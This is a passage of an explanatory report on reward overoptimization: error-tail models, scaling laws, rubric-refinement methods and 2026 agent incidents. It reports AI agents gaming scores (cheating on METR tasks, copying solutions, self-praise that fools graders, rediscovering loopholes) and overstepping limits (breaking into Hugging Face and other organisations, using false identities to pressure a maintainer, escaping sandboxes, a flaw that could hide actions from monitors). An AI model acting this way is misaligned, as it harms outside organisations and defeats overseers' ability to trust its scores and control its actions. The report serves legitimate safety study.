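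If the error depends on the true value, stronger optimisation can make outputs worse even when every error is normally distributed. Suppose there are equal numbers of good outputs, with a true value of 1, and bad outputs, with a true value of −1. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. Among outputs that score above 1, good ones outnumber bad ones by about three to one. Above 3 the numbers are equal, and above 5 there are about 43 bad outputs for every good one. Bad outputs need a larger error to reach any given threshold, but their errors also vary more, which matters more as the threshold rises.

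Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is normally distributed and its spread is greatest at one true value, selecting ever higher scores leads to outputs with that value. When that value is below average, the end result is worse than choosing at random. This happened in their simulations, even in a case where the score ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly, so good average accuracy does not rule out harm from selecting the highest scores.

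Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. True value is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre outputs, whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. They say expected true value approaches 0 as the score rises, but it approaches 1, because the mediocre outputs that reach very high scores are mostly those near the top of the range. Their point still holds, since expected true value levels off however high the score goes.

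Capping a reward can also cause new errors, because the cap removes the heavy tail from the reward but not from the actual outcomes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent whose reward is capped in both directions has no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses, although these may matter most to the owner.

### How true reward turns down

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known measurements of this problem in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the outputs.

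The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, true reward returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond the distance where it returns to that level, both formulas imply a worse result than the initial model's.

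Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. Making the optimised model larger had little effect on where the gold score peaked, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

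Independent normal error cannot explain these curves, because true reward would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from optimisation pushing outputs beyond the range the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond some length. Kwa and colleagues also favour explaining the decline by dependence between error and true value, because the open reward models they examined seemed light-tailed. They mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

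*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also accounts for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, extra optimisation is wasted or harmful, and ten times as much data raises that threshold by only about 2.3 nats.

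The experiments behind this law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root form fitted well, although log M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. In the pure square-root form, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. The law describes the best result a developer can get by stopping at the peak, so it doesn't predict what happens if the developer continues past it. The gold standard is itself a model, so the law also leaves out any difference between that model and what people want.

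Which outputs are labelled may matter as much as how many. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports that, in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the reward with labels on the model's ordinary outputs left reward hacking in place, because those outputs rarely included the ones that later training would favour. Labels on "envelope" samples, chosen to reach the favoured outputs, reduced the hacking. This fits the selection model, in which accuracy on typical outputs gives little assurance that extreme scores are accurate.

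### Errors among the best responses

Rubrics seem less prone to this problem than learned reward models because their criteria are explicit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse where a mistaken reward does most harm. In their model, training with a KL penalty of strength β weights each output in proportion to e^(u/β), where u is the percentile of its score, from 0 to 1. If β is 0.1, the highest-scoring output gets about 148 times the weight of the median one.

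Mistakes about the highest-scoring outputs therefore matter most. Suppose a reward ranks the worse half of outputs correctly but reverses the order of the better half. As the penalty weakens, the model ends up producing outputs of median quality, no better on average than before training. If the reward instead reverses only the worse half, the model ends up producing the best outputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward needs to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. Their formula weights each output according to its score, so a worthless output with a top score does even more harm than a good one ranked too high.

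They then measured how well rubrics judge high-quality answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also served as the standard of true quality. The initial rubrics picked the better of two answers 66 per cent of the time when both came from a weaker model, and 40 per cent of the time when both came from a stronger one. Ties counted as mistakes, so the lower figure isn't worse than guessing, but it does show that the rubrics often could not tell good answers apart.

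A language model refined the rubrics by comparing pairs of strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. This raised accuracy on good answers to between 46 and 49 per cent. An eight-billion-parameter model trained with the best version of the refined rubrics won 34 per cent of comparisons with a stronger model on medical questions, up from 22 per cent with the initial rubrics.

In longer training runs, the models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics using several strong and varied answers postponed the decline but did not prevent it. The decline happened even though Zhang and colleagues had deliberately used the same model to write the rubrics and judge the results, which removes disagreement between the two. In practice, verifier errors and attributes missing from the rubric add to the decline.

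### When exploits dominate a score

METR (2026) found a practical example in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about hidden tests.

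The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and estimates beyond 270 hours are far outside the range where it trusts its tasks. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. A training reward that did not detect the exploits would have scored them as successes, as in the last row.

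This evaluation does not measure an error's tail, because each attempt at a task has a limited score and METR did not sample errors to see how quickly large ones become rare. The results do illustrate the failure of independence described above. On several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model's limits, every attempt that METR would otherwise have used involved cheating, so discarding those attempts left no data. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might produce a different mixture of honest and dishonest successes in another setting.

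## Is the reach of AI agents narrow?

A flawed reward does little harm if the agent pursuing it cannot push anything important down very far, even where the other conditions fail.

Narrow reach can turn a loss of utility into a gain, as on the recommendation platform, which starts with a utility of 16. If the agent cannot push diversity and well-being below floors of 4 each, they use 32 of the budget of 100, leaving 68 for the measured attributes, revenue and engagement. Full optimisation then raises revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, for a utility of 19.7, compared with 14.1 when the floors are 0.

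| Floor under each omitted attribute | Final level of each measured attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |

Reach can also be too narrow. With floors of 7, the agent cannot change anything, and the platform gains nothing from having it.

Floors depend on the number of agents. Suppose one copy of the recommender can lower diversity and well-being by only 0.02 each. Then 150 copies can bring both down from 7 to 4, which is close to the best outcome, but 350 copies can bring them to 0. A developer who tests a single copy would learn little about what the group can do.

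### What keeps reach narrow

The simplest limit on an AI agent's reach is its ability, though this protection weakens as models improve. In Marklund and colleagues' energy-grid example, an agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

Limited permissions keep an agent away from things it could otherwise damage. This protection works only if the restrictions hold and the people in charge don't grant more access than the task needs.

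Short tasks give an agent less time to find a harmful route and small effects less time to add up. But a time limit on each run doesn't limit a group of agents if one can leave notes or accounts for the next.

Outside institutions can stop or repair damage. Reviewers reject bad code, banks reverse payments, and companies restore lost data from backups. They can do this only if somebody notices the problem, and they cannot make a leaked secret private again.

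### A level of optimisation that beats doing nothing

The platform does best when the agent can push diversity and well-being down to 5 and no further. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline, V₀, is the best expected true value a policy can achieve without information about the world or what people want. In the grid example, V₀ is the value the electricity company keeps if the agent does nothing.

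The agent assigns a probability to each policy, and these probabilities, P, maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P‖P₀)

P₀ divides probability equally among the best uninformed policies. D is the KL divergence, the measure of drift that developers use in training. λ represents optimisation pressure. When λ is close to 0, the agent's behaviour stays close to P₀, and when λ is very large, the agent is almost a pure maximiser.

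The theorem is that, however tightly information about what people want is limited, some proxy within the limit and some λ above 0 give an expected true value above V₀. It requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in how well they turn out. If they could not differ, favouring one over another would gain nothing.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 plans look equally good in advance. Of these, 899 achieve nothing and have a proxy score of 0. Another 100 have a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 1. The last is a disaster, with a true value of −1 but the highest proxy score, 2. The formula gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score).

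| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

True value peaks at about four times the baseline when λ is near 2.5 and falls below the baseline by λ = 4. The proxy score rises throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

The theorem does not show how to find the right level of pressure. It also guarantees a good level only for some suitable proxy, which may not be the developer's, and the improvement over V₀ may be tiny. The right level also depends on the environment, since more pressure would always help without the disastrous plan. In practice, a developer needs a better measure of true value to know when to stop, such as the stronger judge that Goel and colleagues used for research plans.

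Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting capabilities by keeping the trained model close to its base model or by stopping training early. Both methods also limit how much value the system can produce, so developers have a commercial reason to train the model further.

### What agents reached during tests in 2026

Three sets of cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026 provide the best official evidence of how far current agents can reach. In the largest incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI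 had launched.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

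The outside investigation was limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models, again tasked with capturing a flag, broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

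Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with the company running the tests meant that they did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

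Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation found new cases in July. Some attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

About 8 per cent of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, while about 0.004 per cent of the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, and it combined a hard task with open internet access and recent models. Neither rate is therefore a general estimate of how often agents take unsanctioned actions.

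### Which incidents show displacement

An agent that damages a real system has a wide reach, but the damage is displacement only if it happened because the agent was optimising its score.

The Hugging Face attack meets this test. The agents harmed other people's security while trying to pass a benchmark. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, then carried on.

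But the attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. They wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The reward had therefore levelled off, and the agents kept going because they had not detected this. This is close to Bostrom's case of an AI that keeps checking its paperclips after it has made enough. It differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which lowering an omitted attribute makes room for a higher score, because here people lost something while the score stayed the same.

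OpenAI also found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment during one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. It reports that training reinforced this behaviour and may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the cybersecurity tests. In one case during training, an agent told to recreate a software package copied the original and earned a high reward.

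The evidence from the Anthropic incidents is more mixed. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but did not stop. This is good evidence of displacement, although in two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real and wrongly decided it was a simulation. A newer internal model stopped when it realised it had broken into a real system.

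A false belief explains much of the damage in these last two cases, so they show wide reach more clearly than a willingness to sacrifice other people's interests for a score. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also points out that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

AISI's worst case shows strong pressure towards displacement, but a person stopped the agent before it did much damage. AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task. Some of the prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

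Later disclosures are mainly evidence of AI agents' reach. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. One group of agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The Commission said the agents had accessed no private information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its website or databases.

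### How much freedom users grant

All three sets of tests ran without some of the safeguards in the developers' products. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the setup and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. This suggests the same model can have a much narrower reach in ordinary use, though OpenAI made the measurement itself.

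Other data support the view that most deployed agents work under tight permissions. The software company Cosmic reports that, in an Anthropic study of how people use agents, about 80 per cent of the agents' tool calls had some safeguard and 73 per cent had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that the study found few agents outside software, which limits the range of things they can affect.

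Human involvement protects people less than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high rate is not a problem in itself. But in a quarter of interactive sessions, users start the agent in a mode that skips the requests.

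Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Long tasks therefore weaken human review as well as giving agents more time.

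An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. If its misses were independent, there would be a 69 per cent chance that at least one of ten dangerous commands in a long session got through. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the product that did better.

Agents also attempt harmful actions in ordinary work. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and it had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked both attempts. Neither case involved a known score, so they are not clear examples of displacement, but they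 show how much one agent can reach when its permissions allow it.

Users give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, the reach of today's agents is narrow partly because users are cautious, and it could widen without any new model.

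### Restrictions after the incidents

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training. AISI decided that its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

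OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and delayed its largest planned training run. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

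These measures did not prevent another incident. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the faults they had used and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

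According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number is evidence of broad reach, but it doesn't measure the damage the agents did.

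Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The restrictions also apply mostly to training and testing in laboratories. For ordinary users, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans in August, and on 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week.

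## Can revising the objective make up for a failed condition?

The five conditions describe an agent that pursues one fixed list of measured attributes. In practice, developers often change the list. When they see a system misbehave, they pause training, rewrite rewards and repair tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to ask whether such updates can keep an agent useful when every version of the list is incomplete.

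### What updates can guarantee

In the extended model, a person checks on the agent at regular intervals. They see every state the world has passed through, and they can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Between checks, the agent optimises the latest proxy.

Without further assumptions, the best result the person can guarantee is zero gain, which they get by switching the agent off immediately (Proposition 3). Otherwise, the agent might raise a measured attribute by 0.001 a day while lowering an omitted one by 1,000 a day. This increases the proxy, as the agent is designed to do, but utility will have fallen by the first check, however early it comes.

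This worst case involves pure waste, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next assume an efficient agent. Such an agent never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, leaves every attribute at least as close to its starting level, and leaves one of them closer. It may still cut community well-being, but only if doing so allows more revenue or engagement. Real agents can violate this assumption, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they caused damage that added nothing to their scores.

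If the agent is efficient, the person can choose a proxy that is safe for small changes (Theorem 3). The proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most extra utility per unit of resources. It gives them the same value they have in true utility when the other attributes stay at their current levels. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. The result requires a clear gap in sensitivity between the included and excluded attributes. It also assumes smooth functions, with returns that never increase and resource costs that never fall as an attribute grows.

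Repeatedly updating the objective continues to produce gains if the agent cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between checks (Proposition 4). Suppose the recommendation platform raises revenue and engagement by 1 a week each, starting from 1, and takes equally from diversity and well-being. A designer who checks after four weeks finds all four attributes at 5 and utility at its peak of 20. If the agent works twice as fast, the designer finds diversity and well-being at zero and utility at 14.1 after the same four weeks.

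The guarantee can also stop applying before the agent reaches the best state. If the agent takes resources only from diversity, then revenue, engagement and diversity all reach about 4.1 while well-being is still 7. These three attributes now tie for the highest sensitivity, but the proxy can include only two. Utility is 19.4 at this point, and Theorem 3 no longer guarantees a safe next step.

Proposition 5 removes this limit by combining updates with a strict constraint on impact. Each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. Utility then converges to the best feasible level. On the platform, the designer could start with a proxy of revenue (1) and well-being (7). The agent brings both to 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. A second proxy does the same for engagement and diversity, which raises utility to 20.

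These results require people to be able to see the omitted attributes, know which ones currently matter most, react before the agent has gone too far, and still change its objective or stop it. The first requirement is easy to overlook because the model limits how many attributes a proxy can contain but lets the person see all of them. A harm that nobody notices cannot prompt an update. The model also leaves out permanent losses, although some real harms are irreversible. In the model, a designer who finds well-being at zero can add it to the next proxy, and the agent will restore it.

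### Changing a rubric while a model trains

A training run can produce thousands of answers at every step, too many for people to read. Developers who want to revise a rubric during training therefore use another language model to find most of what needs revising.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) revises the rubric at every training step. The model being trained answers a question several times, and so does a comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini then compares eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per question. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

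The method can catch habits that the rubric's writers did not foresee. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learned to praise their own answers, for example by adding a line that calls the following advice the most relevant. This self-praise often fooled the grader.

They also prove that the error in each training update is at most a model-dependent factor times the total weight of the omitted criteria. If a rubric omits criteria worth 10 points and the comparison recovers criteria worth 4 of those points, this limit falls by 40 per cent. The proof assumes that the rubric's criteria reflect what people want, that their weights are right, and that the grader applies them correctly, so a mistaken new criterion could make the update worse.

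The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general and scientific questions and compared the method with training on the human-written rubrics alone. The gains were up to 8 per cent on held-out questions and on outside tests, including GPQA and two benchmarks in which a language model compares whole answers. These scores measure quality, not how much reward hacking remained.

*Rubric Dropout* changes the rubric only by removing criteria. At each step, it drops a random share of them, usually 30 to 50 per cent, but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with one another. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only when that criterion is kept.

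The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 training steps. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Measure on the outside benchmark (%) | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
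|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score, steps 400 to 600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited, steps 400 to 600 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout barely changed the medical model's peak performance, but it slowed the decline afterwards. Much of the hacking remained. By step 600, the science model had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

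Dropout differs from the updates in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because it never adds a missing attribute, so answers still get no credit for anything the full rubric omits. Averaged over many steps, before GRPO rescales the scores, dropout multiplies all score differences between answers by the same factor. The researchers who studied dropout suggest that it works by adding noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion, but they treat this explanation as unproven.

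Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words, and a surviving copy can keep rewarding the same shortcut. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria as a block raises this to 50 per cent. It improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. Chance may explain some of this gain, because the results conflict in the one setting that the researchers ran twice. Block dropout scored higher in the comparison they report, by 25.9 to 23.1, but ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs, by 26.2 to 25.1.

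*MetaRubric* targets cases where a model grading an answer gives credit for something the answer does not contain. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70 per cent.

Their method trains in stages, and the rubric stays fixed during each one. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. When the stage ends, the method gives more weight to types of criteria that the model keeps failing, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria. A rewrite takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out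 answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement has not changed.

The researchers compared this with ordinary GRPO and three other training algorithms. One test was PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts.

| Model | GRPO (%) | Best of the other algorithms (%) | *MetaRubric* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
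| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

The gains over GRPO are large, but another algorithm achieved most of them. PubMedQA accuracy is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it isn't an omitted attribute, since the training rubric explicitly rewards the correct decision. On the harder HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B improved from 10.6 to 13.0 per cent with the revised rubric, while Dr. GRPO reached 13.3 per cent. Each configuration ran only once, and the main results are scores for finished models, which don't measure how much false credit remained.

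When the researchers started again with the final rubric and left it fixed, Qwen3-4B scored only 9.0 per cent on HealthBench, below the 10.6 per cent from ordinary GRPO. This also fits the theory, since the right proxy depends on the current state according to Theorem 3. A rubric adjusted to a trained model's remaining errors may therefore be a poor guide for an untrained one. If so, developers cannot simply perfect a rubric once and reuse it.

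Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, nevertheless try to find the flaws before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks under the rubric. Asked for the capital of France, it might correctly name Paris but place the city in Asia. If a second model confirms that the defect is serious, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

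Grading with the resulting rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. The revised rubrics had hardly any extra criteria. On one set of benchmarks, the average rose from 4.4 to 4.7 per question. Accuracy was only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

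Yang and colleagues then trained three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, and their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. After a correction for length, the smallest model's win rate on one benchmark was 24.3 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent before training and 18.2 per cent after training with the one-attempt rubrics. This gain suggests that the models were not just writing more. Yang and colleagues call it indirect evidence of less reward hacking, but it doesn't show what new exploits the models found once training began.

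These methods meet some of the theory's requirements better than others. Rezaei and colleagues' updates are fast, since they come at every step. But the model that revises the rubric receives only the text of the answers, so it can detect that an answer has become long or boastful, but not that a user followed it and came to harm. It also sets the weight of each new criterion itself. Comparing a model with its version from the previous step could miss slow drift, because the two versions share nearly all the same habits. However, Rezaei and colleagues found that this comparison works about as well as using the original model.

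### Exploits spread before anyone fixes them

In the dropout experiments with the full rubric, the largest model's quality peaked at about step 240 in medicine and step 200 in science, then fell while the training judge's scores kept rising. Goel and colleagues saw their research-plan scores diverge after about 120 steps. A developer who graded answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge could therefore check quality several times before it began to fall, and stop training soon after it did. But the stronger judge in the dropout study cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, and there may be no stronger judge for the most capable model.

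Flaws in a test environment can spread widely too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes these from flaws in the reward because they need different repairs. A developer fixes a bad reward by changing what earns points, and a leaky environment by closing the leak. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains a common leak in coding tasks. Developers build a task from a real bug and its later fix, and give the agent the project as it stood before the fix. If they fail to remove the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix.

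*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early training run, models copied existing solutions from places such as installed packages and leftover source code. They did this in 12 per cent of all attempts in one coding environment, and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward, so a large part of what training reinforced was copying. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files from tampering.

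It is much less clear how quickly developers notice and fix such flaws. There seems to be no public record showing, for a single training run, when an exploit appeared, when the developers noticed it and when they fixed it. Even with those dates, days and training steps would be hard to compare, because how long a step takes depends on the model, the task and the hardware.

How quickly a developer notices an exploit may matter more than how quickly it revises the objective. A developer who pauses training has used the off switch in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and the exploit cannot grow stronger during the pause. The danger is greatest before anyone notices. Anthropic, for example, found the break-ins by its own models only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

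### Do patches remove a behaviour or move it?

A repair can stop one exploit without removing the incentive behind it. To tell whether this has happened, researchers must measure both the patched behaviour and what replaces it. *Maco-RL* reports that training stayed stable for 100 steps after repairs to a lenient grader, but this does not rule out a new exploit, because a model can also earn a steady reward by cheating.

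Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes governments or institutions later closed. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote strategies to score well under each set of rules and was not told to look for loopholes. After each round of training, a language model turned every successful exploit into a new rule, and strategies that broke the new rules earned nothing.

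During training, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the historical loopholes. The same model found 43 per cent when given a growing list of patches but no training, so learning from the reward helped it find more.

Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end. Later strategies often used the same mechanism as before, in language that complied with the patches, for example in simulations of drug patents and credit cards. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism alone. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first discovery, but the model still found most of the loopholes.

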